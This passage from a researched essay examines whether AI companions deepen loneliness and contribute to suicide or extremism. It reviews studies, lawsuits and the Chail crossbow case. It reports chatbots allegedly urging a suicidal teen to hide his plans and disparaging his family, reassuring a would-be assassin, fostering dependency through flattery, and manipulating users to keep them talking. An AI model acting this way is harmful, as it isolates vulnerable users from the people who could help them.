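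Another problem is that Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, and one answer is a rough guide to how someone has felt for four months. Suppose that two people give the same answer in January, but one of them is lonelier and so uses a chatbot more. Her heavier use will then "predict" her loneliness in May, although it only reflected loneliness that the question had missed. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, which seems right. The study makes it more plausible that social use of chatbots adds to loneliness, but only an experiment lasting months could show that it does.

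A one-off survey is harder still to interpret. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The same Stanford group also ran the year-long survey that linked heavier use to less time with people. Users who said companionship was their main reason for using the app had lower wellbeing than those who used it as intensively for other reasons. The gap was wider among those who confided more in the chatbots or used them more intensively.

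The researchers did not find these last two patterns when they identified companionship by how people described their chatbots instead of by why people said they used them. The wellbeing score also includes questions about loneliness, social support and belonging, so people who seek company from an app because they lack it elsewhere will score lower on those questions from the outset.

The content of the chats is another reason to suspect reverse causation. In conversations where users revealed a great deal, the most common subject was emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in distress have more to confide than people who are content. Confiding in friends usually goes with greater wellbeing, and the opposite result for chatbots may largely reflect who confides in them and when.

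Researchers at Aalto University in Finland studied a longer period, comparing the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users, from a year before they first mentioned the app to a year after, with posts by similar people. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the Replika users began writing more about relationships, and that their posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking than those of the comparison groups. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks that unfailing support from an AI makes human relationships seem more demanding, so that "people stop reaching out".

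The researchers used posts from the year beforehand to match each user with people who had been writing in similar ways. This matching helps, but it can't account for a crisis that begins just as someone downloads Replika. If a user's wife had just died, his posts would become sadder that year with or without an app. The team also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to the companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship.

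### Who gains and who loses

Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University and two colleagues argue that whether AI companions are good or bad depends on the user. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) sets out their case, which also appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. People with strong families and friendships, they say, use a companion to supplement those relationships, for example by rehearsing a hard conversation or getting through an evening when everyone is busy. Isolated people use it in place of human company. They then get less practice with people and lose some of their social skills, which makes company harder to find. The researchers call this a "rich-get-richer" pattern. Robert Kraut's team found the same pattern among internet users in 2002, when going online predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes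 for introverts and people with little support.

There is some evidence that isolated people rely more on AI companions. In the Character.AI survey, users with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to say they came for companionship, and they confided slightly more in the chatbots. *The Loneliness Divide* also describes a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely.

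But the argument also depends on isolated people benefiting less, or suffering more, from the same use, and the evidence mostly goes against this. Zhang and colleagues found that the link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was no stronger among people with few close ties, and their analysis favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by more than six to one. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported that intense use among people with smaller networks went with poor wellbeing. But in the underlying paper's figures, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing overall, and the link was stronger for people with small networks (about 0.36 at one standard deviation below average) than for people with large ones (about 0.14). The researchers took this to mean that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends,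 but people with few friends getting more out of the app would explain it equally well.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Guangzhou, China, where they surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, after adjusting for health, household and familiarity with technology. The difference was 1.6 points on a three-question loneliness scale for people with relatively few human ties, and 0.7 points for people with relatively many. Ordinary reverse causation can't explain this, because if lonely people sought out AI, users would be lonelier than non-users. Selection still could, because an isolated woman of 75 who learns to chat with an AI may be more resourceful than a neighbour who doesn't. A large Japanese study, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, found that the association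 between companion use and higher wellbeing was strongest among very lonely people.

How people use a companion may matter more than how many friends they have. Among the 168 older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company, those who became upset when it was unavailable, or struggled to limit their use, were lonelier. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) found something similar in 404 regular users of companion chatbots. The amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness, but problematic use, neuroticism and the size of people's social networks did.

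Isolated people also have less contact for an AI to displace. If a housebound man's alternative to Replika is television, even an hour's relief is a gain. But with less loneliness to push him, he may be less likely to join a lunch club or answer an old friend's letter. Surveys of how people feel now won't detect that loss, and the controlled experiments mostly recruited people who were not especially isolated. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips and says that a starving person should eat chips if there is nothing else, but that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

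Technology can also bring isolated people back into contact with others. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a three-month study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone received an Amazon Echo, a voice assistant. Their loneliness fell slightly, and it fell more among those whose device had a screen. Valerie Jones, who led the study, recalls a man in his sixties using his to video-call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. "His face lit up" when she answered from her combine harvester.

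## What isolation does to health and to the risk of suicide

An AI companion that relieves loneliness can protect its user's health only to the extent that the harm comes from feeling lonely rather than from a lack of human contact.

The psychologists Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, argued that people need relationships much as they need food. They counted something as a need, rather than a want, if going without it makes people ill or disturbed and not just unhappy for a while. On their account, belonging requires frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, within lasting relationships in which each person cares about the other's welfare. A commuter who chats with a different stranger every morning lacks the relationship, and a woman whose devoted sister lives abroad and rarely calls lacks the contact, so neither should be fully satisfied.

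Baumeister and Leary also thought that people could partly replace one relationship with another, and that people with enough relationships would stop looking for more. If an AI companion counted as a relationship, that would be one reason to expect its users to seek people out less. Baumeister and Leary accepted that their theory would be wrong if many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation.

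### Isolation and early death

*Loneliness and Social Isolation as Risk Factors for Mortality* (2015), by Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues, pooled 70 studies that followed a total of 3.4 million people for an average of seven years. It reported that socially isolated people were 29% more likely than others to die during the follow-up, and lonely people 26% more likely.

Newer reviews give similar figures for isolation and lower ones for loneliness. Wang and colleagues (2023) combined 90 studies of 2.2 million people and found that the risk of death was 32% higher with isolation and 14% higher with loneliness, according to *Loneliness without an epidemic*, a review of research on American men. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone*, which covers 86 studies of older adults, puts the increases at 35% and 14%. *Association of loneliness with all-cause mortality* (Rico-Uribe, Caballero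 and colleagues, 2018) gave an earlier estimate of 22% for loneliness. If 10 in every 1,000 people with ordinary social lives died in a given year, a 32% increase would mean about 13 deaths per 1,000 isolated people.

Results vary a lot around these averages. Naito, McKee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social isolation as a risk factor for all-cause mortality* that researchers measure isolation in different ways, which makes the size of any effect unclear. One researcher may ask whether people are married, and another how often they see friends.

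The larger problem is confounding, where something else causes both the isolation and the deaths. A man with failing lungs stops going to the pub, and a few years later his lungs kill him. He would appear in the data as an isolated person who died early, even if more company would not have added a day to his life. Epidemiologists can calculate how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain a whole association. For a relative risk of 1.32, the calculation is:

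1.32 + √(1.32 × 0.32) ≈ 2.0

To fully explain the link between isolation and death, a hidden factor would have to be linked to a doubling of both, beyond what the researchers had already adjusted for. Frailty could plausibly come close. For loneliness, where the estimate is 1.14, a factor linked to increases of about 54% in both loneliness and death would be enough.

In *Contribution of risk factors to excess mortality in isolated and lonely individuals* (2017), Elovainio and colleagues analysed data on 466,901 people in the UK Biobank health study. After they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and chronic disease, isolated people died at a rate 73% higher than others, and lonely people at a rate 38% higher. When they also adjusted for income, smoking, depression, self-rated health and similar factors, the excess fell to 26% for isolation and disappeared for loneliness. This second adjustment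 may remove part of the real effect, because isolation and loneliness can themselves make people depressed or lead them to smoke.

Experiments avoid the problem of confounding. In the largest relevant one, the ENRICHD trial, which reported in 2003, researchers randomly assigned 2,481 Americans who had recently had a heart attack, and who were depressed or had little social support, to psychological treatment or usual care. The treatment somewhat improved depression and support, but after an average of 29 months, about 76% of each group were alive and had not had another heart attack. The trial shows that making people feel better supported need not lengthen their lives. It doesn't show that company makes no difference, because the improvement in support was modest and therapists can't give a patient a spouse or a circle of friends.

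For AI companions, this suggests that relief from loneliness is worth having for its own sake but probably won't do much to prevent early death. Some of the benefit of company is practical. A daughter who hears her father slurring his words, for example, can call an ambulance. An AI could remind him to take his tablets, and perhaps notice the slurring too, but it would still need to send someone to help him. It would also be a mistake to estimate a number of deaths from the small fall in contact that Zhao and colleagues attributed to AI use. Most of the mortality studies compare very isolated people with everyone else, and seeing friends slightly less often does not make a person very isolated.

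### The interpersonal theory of suicide

Suicide is the cause of death that psychologists have most directly tied to the need to belong. (Anyone in the United States who is having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have similar lines.)

The psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed the interpersonal theory of suicide in 2005, and Kimberly Van Orden, Joiner and others set it out in more detail in 2010. They wanted to explain why most people who think about suicide never attempt it. They argued that wanting to die and being able to act on the wish have different causes.

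The theory begins with two painful feelings. Thwarted belongingness is the sense of being alone and lacking relationships in which care goes both ways. Perceived burdensomeness is what *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, a review of the main theories, describes as feeling expendable or that one's life is a liability to others. These feelings can lead to passive suicidal thoughts, such as thinking one would be better off dead. If someone has both feelings and loses hope that either will change, the theory predicts an active wish to die.

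Even then, fear holds most people back. According to the theory, a person also needs the capability to act, meaning a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain. People acquire this capability mainly through repeated painful or frightening experiences, such as abuse or combat, though *How Is the Presence of Company Related to Thwarted Belongingness* notes that genetics may also contribute. Loneliness does not contribute to it, and a very lonely person without it should, on this theory, be at little risk of a serious attempt.

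The word "perceived" matters because the theory concerns what people believe about their relationships. A father whose children love him may be convinced that they would manage better without him. His children could tell him he is wrong if they knew he believed this.

### How well the theory predicts

If T stands for thwarted belongingness and B for perceived burdensomeness, the theory's prediction about suicidal thoughts looks roughly like this:

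suicidal thoughts = a × T + b × B + c × (T × B)

Almost any account of suicide would predict that lonely people, and people who feel they are a burden, have more suicidal thoughts. The theory's distinctive prediction is that c is large, so that the two feelings together increase suicidal thoughts much more than their separate effects would suggest. For attempts, the theory predicts a similar three-way interaction between the two feelings and capability.

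Chu and colleagues (2017) ran the main test, a meta-analysis of 122 samples from the theory's first decade of research. Both combinations were linked to suicide risk, but the effects were modest, and combinations that the theory doesn't propose predicted risk about as well. Much of this research also measured everything at a single point in time and asked about past attempts. Because an attempt is itself painful and frightening, people may have acquired the capability from the attempt it was supposed to explain.

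Studies that follow people over time avoid this problem, and their results have been worse for the theory. *Interpersonal theory of suicide*, a prospective study, followed 308 psychiatric in-patients for 12 months after they were admitted for severe suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. The three-way combination did not predict who would later attempt suicide. Perceived burdensomeness alone did, but only moderately well. If we compared a patient who later attempted suicide with one who didn't, the first would have had the higher burdensomeness score about 73% of the time. All of these patients were already at high risk, which makes it harder to tell them apart, so the theory might do better in the general population. But the theory is supposed to explain the step from suicidal thoughts to an attempt. When the review of theories appeared, no one had tested the whole model in adolescents,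 who are the subject of the best-known lawsuits about chatbots.

In *The emperor's new clothes?* (2020), Heidi Hjelmeland and Birthe Loa Knizek argue that the interpersonal theory of suicide reduces suicide to a few psychological factors and leaves out the circumstances that give those factors their meaning. A farmer who has lost his land and a teenager whose classmates bully her might give the same answers on a questionnaire about feeling like a burden, but need quite different help.

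The theory therefore predicts poorly who will attempt suicide. It is still useful for thinking about AI companions, because it separates several things people get from each other, which a chatbot might supply to very different degrees.

### What a companion could supply

*First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* describes thwarted belongingness as multidimensional, and Van Orden's version divides it into loneliness and the absence of reciprocal care. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues showed that an AI companion can relieve loneliness for an evening. Reciprocal care is harder to provide, because the user has to care for someone and be cared for by someone.

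Many users feel that their companion cares about them, and since the theory concerns beliefs, this feeling might matter even if the companion doesn't actually care. It is less clear that users can care for a companion in return. They can't drive Replika to the hospital or lend it money, and no one has shown that forgetting about it for a month harms it. Some users still try. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius et al., 2022), a study of posts from a Reddit forum about Replika, found users who felt that it had needs and emotions they had to attend to, and described this as part of an unhealthy dependence. Someone who stays up late because he is worried about upsetting an app has taken on the duties of a friendship without helping a friend.

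Baumeister and Leary's second requirement also included stability, which a company can't promise. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. People who have confided in one of its characters for years don't know who will own that character next year or whether it will still exist.

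Perceived burdensomeness may matter more than either part of belonging, given the results of the hospital study. A woman who believes that she exhausts her friends may say nothing to them, but she has no reason to think that she is exhausting ChatGPT. Talking to it could get her through a bad night, and it might persuade her to ring one of them. But if she talks only to the chatbot, she may go on believing that she is a burden, because she never finds out how her friends would have reacted. People also learn that they are not a burden by being useful. A colleague who asks for her advice gives her evidence that she is worth having around, and a chatbot that needs nothing from her can't do that. Although much has been written about loneliness, nobody has tested whether AI companions make people feel more or less of a burden.

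### Students who credited Replika with helping

The best-known evidence that an AI companion can prevent suicide comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024). *The Loneliness Divide* also drew on this survey of 1,006 students, most of them lonely. Thirty of the students, or 3%, said that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts or kept them from an attempt.

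The students reported this without being asked, and there is no good reason to dismiss what they said. But the 3% can't be read as a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the 1,006 had been suicidal, or how many of the thirty would have survived without Replika. Everyone in the survey had used the app for at least a month, so it missed people who had tried Replika in a crisis, found it useless and deleted it, and it could not have included anyone who had died. The researchers also didn't ask whether Replika had ever made suicidal thoughts worse, so the survey can't be used to compare lives saved with harm done. The students were also using a much weaker system than today's, one that combined an early language model with scripted replies.

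Later work has not settled the matter. The Aalto University study of Reddit posts suggested the opposite, but its Replika users may already have been in crisis. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression fell more in the group that used it than in a waiting-list group. That is much stronger evidence than a survey, but the trial was not designed to test whether Therabot prevents suicide. The researchers also designed Therabot with clinicians and monitored its messages, whereas an app that anyone can download has no such supervision.

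### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, says that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and within months was confiding in it more than in anyone else. It alleges that ChatGPT drew him away from relatives he felt close to and had relied on. When he said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The complaint also alleges that when he wrote of wanting someone at home to find out and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. If the quotations are accurate and fairly presented, ChatGPT gave him isolating replies, which make a user less likely to turn to other people, when he most needed to turn to someone.

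OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It says that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged Adam to seek help and that he got around its safeguards, according to Shafaq News' *Chatbot suicide suit* (2025), which relays a report by TechCrunch. The family's lawyer accuses the company of shifting the blame. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a chatbot could recommend a helpline many times over several months and still, on one night, discourage a boy from telling his mother. A court should be able to establish from the written records what ChatGPT wrote, but it will be much harder to establish what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had written something else.

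The Raine case is now one of many. In *Superior Court of California's ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (2026)*, an order of 3 February, a judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI before one court. The plaintiffs who requested this allege that ChatGPT fostered dependency through features such as memory for personal details, flattery and constant availability "capable of supplanting human relationships". By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In a separate federal case over two deaths, a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Nine states have also sued OpenAI. The eight that filed in October cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human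 emotion as evidence that the company set out to build dependency, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

None of these rulings decided whether a chatbot contributed to anyone's death. The first prominent case didn't decide this either. Megan Garcia brought it against Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died in 2024. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The parties settled before a jury heard the evidence.

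The Florida judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's complaint was about specific features of its design, a decision that matters for later cases. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If ChatGPT is a product, the families suing OpenAI can win by showing that a defect in its design caused the harm, without having to prove that OpenAI was careless.

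The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often chatbots contribute to suicide. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so if they resembled the world's population, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone. Many would have mentioned their distress to it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which at its present size would be well over a million people a week. If ChatGPT responded even slightly better or worse in these conversations, it could affect many people, and the difference would not show up in a list of court cases.

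The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, doesn't fit the interpersonal theory well. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes him as the youngest of five siblings and the peacemaker among his friends. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him he was bound to suffer. These are one side's claims, and families often don't know how lonely a teenager is. But if the claims are right, a boy with plenty of people around him was harmed by what ChatGPT persuaded him to believe, and counting his friends would not have shown that anything was wrong.

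## Whether isolation leads towards extremism and violence

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept, and in rare cases use, violence for a cause. Many people picture attackers as loners, but the main theories of radicalization give at least as much weight to the people someone spends time with as to isolation. If isolation does push people towards violence, an AI that reduced its users' contact with others could make a few of them more dangerous.

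### Need, narrative and network

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues trace radicalization to a need, a narrative and a network, and call this the 3N model. The need is to matter, and the narrative presents violence against some enemy as a way to do so. People in the network endorse the narrative and, according to *Radicalization Leading to Violence*, a test of the model, reward those who act on it with status and veneration. Suppose a man loses his job and feels like a nobody. He reads that foreigners have stolen his country and that fighting them would make him a hero. His friends agree, and they praise someone who set fire to a migrants' hostel. On Kruglanski's account, the man is dangerous because all three elements are present.

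Isolation can help to create a need for significance. *From Oppression to Violence* lists social alienation, along with humiliation, among the losses that can trigger this need. Isolation can also make a violent group more attractive, since the group offers company as well as a cause. But someone who stays alone has nobody to endorse his plans, and *The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism* notes that violence typically requires such support. Its example is the network around Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols, who met in the US Army and were both convicted over the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Since a network can evidently be very small, it is reasonable to ask whether a chatbot could be one.

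Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate radical opinion from radical action and picture each as a pyramid, with fewer people at each higher level. The opinion pyramid rises from people who sympathise with violence, through those who justify it, to those who feel personally obliged to act. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists, to terrorists. Someone near the top of one pyramid may be at the bottom of the other. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, report that fewer than 1% of people with radical opinions ever act on them violently.

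The pyramids don't explain why people move up them, but McCauley and Moskalenko have suggested that grievances and thrill-seeking push people up, while a bond with their parents may hold them back. On this view, isolation matters because it removes people who would restrain someone. People can also join a violent group without sharing much of its ideology. *Why People Enter and Embrace Violent Groups* cites evidence that attendance at religious services predicts support for suicide attacks better than religious devotion does, which suggests that belonging to a group can matter more than believing in its ideas.

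### Experiments on exclusion

Psychologists can make people feel excluded for a few minutes, often with a computer game in which the other players stop throwing them the ball. *Ostracism and Interest in Extreme Groups* (Hales, 2014) found that after someone tried to recruit them, excluded participants were more willing than included ones to attend a meeting of an extreme group. When Hales tried to repeat the result without personal contact, exclusion made no difference. He suggested that exclusion makes people easier to recruit only if they have already met a member. That would fit the emphasis on networks, but he proposed it after seeing the results, and the original finding might be unreliable.

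His definition of an extreme group was also broad, so interest in one did not necessarily mean a move towards terrorism. In an accompanying survey, people who often felt excluded were more interested in the Westboro Baptist Church, an American group known for its anti-gay pickets, but also in Mormonism and Alcoholics Anonymous, which people join to stop drinking.

Other experimenters studied extremism more directly by telling participants about a terrorist organisation that fought for democracy and animal protection. Excluded participants favoured more extreme ways of supporting it than the others did. However, agreeing with such a group in a questionnaire carries no risk, and Pfundmair, Wood and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as initial in *How social exclusion makes radicalism flourish*.

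Outside the laboratory, extremism can cause isolation. Participants in *Extremism Leads to Ostracism* rated how willing they would be to shun each of 40 people who belonged to various activist groups. They were more willing to shun members of groups that took extreme action, especially if the group's cause was good.

*Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* examines 206 radicalized people and compares those who turned to terrorist violence with those who did not. The violent group was more isolated than the others only after radicalization had begun. During that process, 86% of the violent group lost some or all of their contact with differing views, compared with 50% of the others. Isolation may therefore do more to keep people committed to violence than to lead them to it, although people who have decided on violence also have good reason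 to avoid anyone who might talk them out of it.

### How strong the link is

Wolfowicz and colleagues combined results from 127 studies in wealthy democracies. They expressed each link as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| What people have or feel | Radical outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Few social contacts or activities | Approving of violence | 0.16 |
| Support from others | Approving of violence | −0.12 |
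| Ready justifications for wrongdoing | Approving of violence | 0.32 |
| Weak attachment to society | Willingness to use violence | 0.18 |
| Connection to their own group | Willingness to use violence | 0.23 |
| A sense of being one with their group | Willingness to use violence | 0.52 |
| Weak attachment to society | Violent behaviour | 0.11 |
| Deviant or radical friends | Violent behaviour | 0.30 |
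| Online contact with extremists | Violent behaviour | 0.31 |
| Previous time in prison | Violent behaviour | 0.63 |

Having few contacts accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people in approval of violence (the correlation squared, 0.16² ≈ 0.026), and having ready justifications accounts for about 10%. The researchers had no estimate of how social contact relates to actual violence. The nearest measure, weak attachment to society, had one of the smaller correlations with violent behaviour. People who felt more connected to their own group tended to be more willing to use violence. Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so the figures cannot show what caused what.

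*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the 12 strongest predictors of willingness to use violence from that review together, on 10,407 people in 40 countries. Three remained consistently important after accounting for the others: justifying violence, an obsessive passion for the cause, and a feeling that others discriminate against one's group. Isolation was not among the 12, so this study can't rule it out. Perceived discrimination is a form of exclusion, but not the kind an AI companion might cause, since a woman with a large family and many friends may still feel that her country rejects people like her.

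Even if isolation did make people more violent, it would be a very poor guide to who will attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in every 100,000 people with ordinary social lives commits an attack and that isolation doubles this risk. Two in every 100,000 isolated people would then commit one, and 99,998 never would. If a tenth of the population were isolated, isolated people would make up this share of the attackers:

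(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.18

More than four in five attackers would not be isolated. Treating isolated people as suspects would be unfair to nearly all of them and miss most attackers. But a tiny risk per person can still matter when many people use a product. If an AI made ten million people isolated, the same assumptions would imply 100 more attackers.

### What an AI companion might contribute

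An AI companion could replace people who would object to violent ideas. If a man tells his sister that someone should burn down the local mosque, she might argue with him, ask what has happened to him lately or call the police. If he tells only a chatbot, she can't do any of these things. This concern is plausible because contact with differing views fell most among people who turned to violence. But someone planning an attack would probably hide it from his sister even without a chatbot, and the fall in contact that Zhao and colleagues attributed to AI use was small.

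A companion could also strengthen a grievance. Someone who thinks an employer rejected him because of his race may be right, but a chatbot has only his account. If it tells him that the whole company is against his people, one rejection could lead him to believe that the world is hostile to them. Developers can train a model to agree with extreme political views, and a model trained to please its users might agree with such views even if nobody intended it to.

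Finally, a companion could itself act as the endorsing network. It can tell a user every night that he is brave and that his mission matters, but it can't introduce him to other members or make him famous among them. Whether its praise satisfies his need to matter probably depends on how much he values its opinion. Researchers could test this by repeating Hales's experiment with a chatbot as the recruiter.

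For now, the evidence that companions contribute to violence in any of these ways comes from individual cases. The most detailed public record concerns a teenager who used Replika in 2021.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. Lee (2023), in *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*, reported for the BBC that Chail's chatbot "girlfriend" had encouraged his plans. That is true, but the judge gave a fuller and more complicated account in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

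Chail had struggled to find settled work after leaving college. His twin sister had gone to university, his grandmother had died, and a psychiatrist for the prosecution described him as socially isolated, lonely, angry and frustrated. He said that he conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar. The Ministry of Defence Police rejected his job application that April. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot could not have given him the idea.

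Chail named his AI companion Sarai and told it within days that he was an assassin. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it didn't think so. On 22 December, he asked about attacking earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. His family believed he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines, so they could not object to his plan.

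Yet Sarai had also told him on 11 December that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. The same chatbot seems to have both encouraged him and helped to stop him. It comforted him both when he wrote about dying and when he wrote about killing sooner, without any steady judgement about what he should do.

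The psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's illness but largely agreed about the chatbot's influence. Dr Brown, who treated him at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, thought that loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, for the prosecution, doubted that Chail was psychotic but agreed that the chatbot's supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas and that Chail believed he and Sarai would be together after death. Chail told Brown that this prospect had been quite a big motive.

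The case fits Kruglanski's theory fairly well. Chail needed a purpose, he had a story of revenge, and he got approval from Sarai. But he had described seeing or imagining four other-worldly figures since childhood, and he told Blackwood that they, too, assured him he was on the right path. He came to identify the female figure with Sarai. We can't know whether he would have gone to Windsor without Replika, or whether he would have fired if he had gone. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in hospital, with a further five years on licence.

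### Attacks involving AI since 2025

More cases have appeared as chatbots have spread. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Tech Against Terrorism, which works on terrorists' use of technology, has a broader list of more than 30 publicly known cases in which it says people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The Czech news site Novinky.cz, in *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026), reported that death toll alongside the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, where eight people died. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months before the attack but had not told the police.

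These counts mostly concern help with an attack. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to build a bomb may have accepted violence long before opening the app, so the request doesn't show that AI radicalized them or cut them off from anyone. As with suicides, some attackers would use ChatGPT even if it had no influence on them. The counts also leave out anyone whom a chatbot talked out of an attack, since the police and the press would rarely hear about that person.

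Investigators could learn more by recovering a suspect's full chat history, as the court did with Chail, and comparing its dates with when the person first accepted violence and when they withdrew from friends. But without a comparison group, even complete records from a dozen attackers couldn't show how often similar conversations end with nobody hurt.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

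An AI can also disagree with its user. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, compared with people who chatted to the AI about something else, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

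Conspiracy theories matter for radicalization because they can give someone a grievance, a culprit and a community of believers, as *Understanding Violent Radicalization and Conspiracy Belief in Dutch Youth Aged 16–25* explains. Lonely people may be more open to such theories, but the evidence is mixed. *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife* describes a 28-year study in which these views appealed most to people who had been relatively lonely as teenagers and became lonelier as they aged. Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues, in *Owners of a conspiratorial heart*, also found that lonelier people believed more conspiracy theories, but two studies that followed people over time showed no sign that loneliness led to conspiracy belief or the reverse.

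The 20% figure may overstate how far people changed their minds. *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, points out that participants rated an AI-written summary of their belief, and that this summary often included the evidence they had given for it. Someone who learned that a photograph was fake might give the summary a lower rating and still think that the moon landing was staged. Even a real drop in belief would not show that people had become less violent, since hardly any believers were going to attack anyone.

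The experiment shows that an AI can challenge people without driving them away, at least in a short conversation. A man's brother may have given up arguing after hearing the same theory every Christmas for ten years, but a chatbot can answer each new piece of evidence the man offers. However, the researchers had told their chatbot to argue. A companion instructed to be warm and supportive might ask the man how long he has felt that nobody believes him, without challenging his theory.

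## How training on approval could reward drawing users away from others

The chatbot that argued people out of conspiracy theories did so because researchers had told it to. Without such an instruction, whether a chatbot challenges users or encourages them to turn to their friends depends largely on which replies its training rewarded.

An isolating reply makes the user less likely to turn to, trust or make up with other people. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her boyfriend forgot her birthday. The chatbot might call him selfish after hearing only her side. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found similar cases, in which Claude labelled users' partners toxic or manipulative and told the users to leave or block them. Severe cases of each problem they looked for appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.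 The chatbot might also tell the woman that it understands her better than her friends do, much as ChatGPT allegedly told Adam Raine that his brother knew only part of him.

Other isolating replies are harder to spot. The chatbot could comfort her for an hour and never suggest ringing the sister she mentioned at the start. Every sentence might be kind, so a rater would have to notice that the suggestion was missing. The chatbot could also make leaving difficult, for example by sounding hurt when she types goodnight. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from De Freitas and colleagues that companion apps manipulate users' emotions. One app, Flourish, did not, so companies can evidently avoid it.

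Some isolating replies are good advice. If the boyfriend hits her, a chatbot that helps her leave him is doing what a good friend would do. "Isolating" describes a reply's effect on her relationships and doesn't imply that the reply was wrong.

### How training changes the mix of replies

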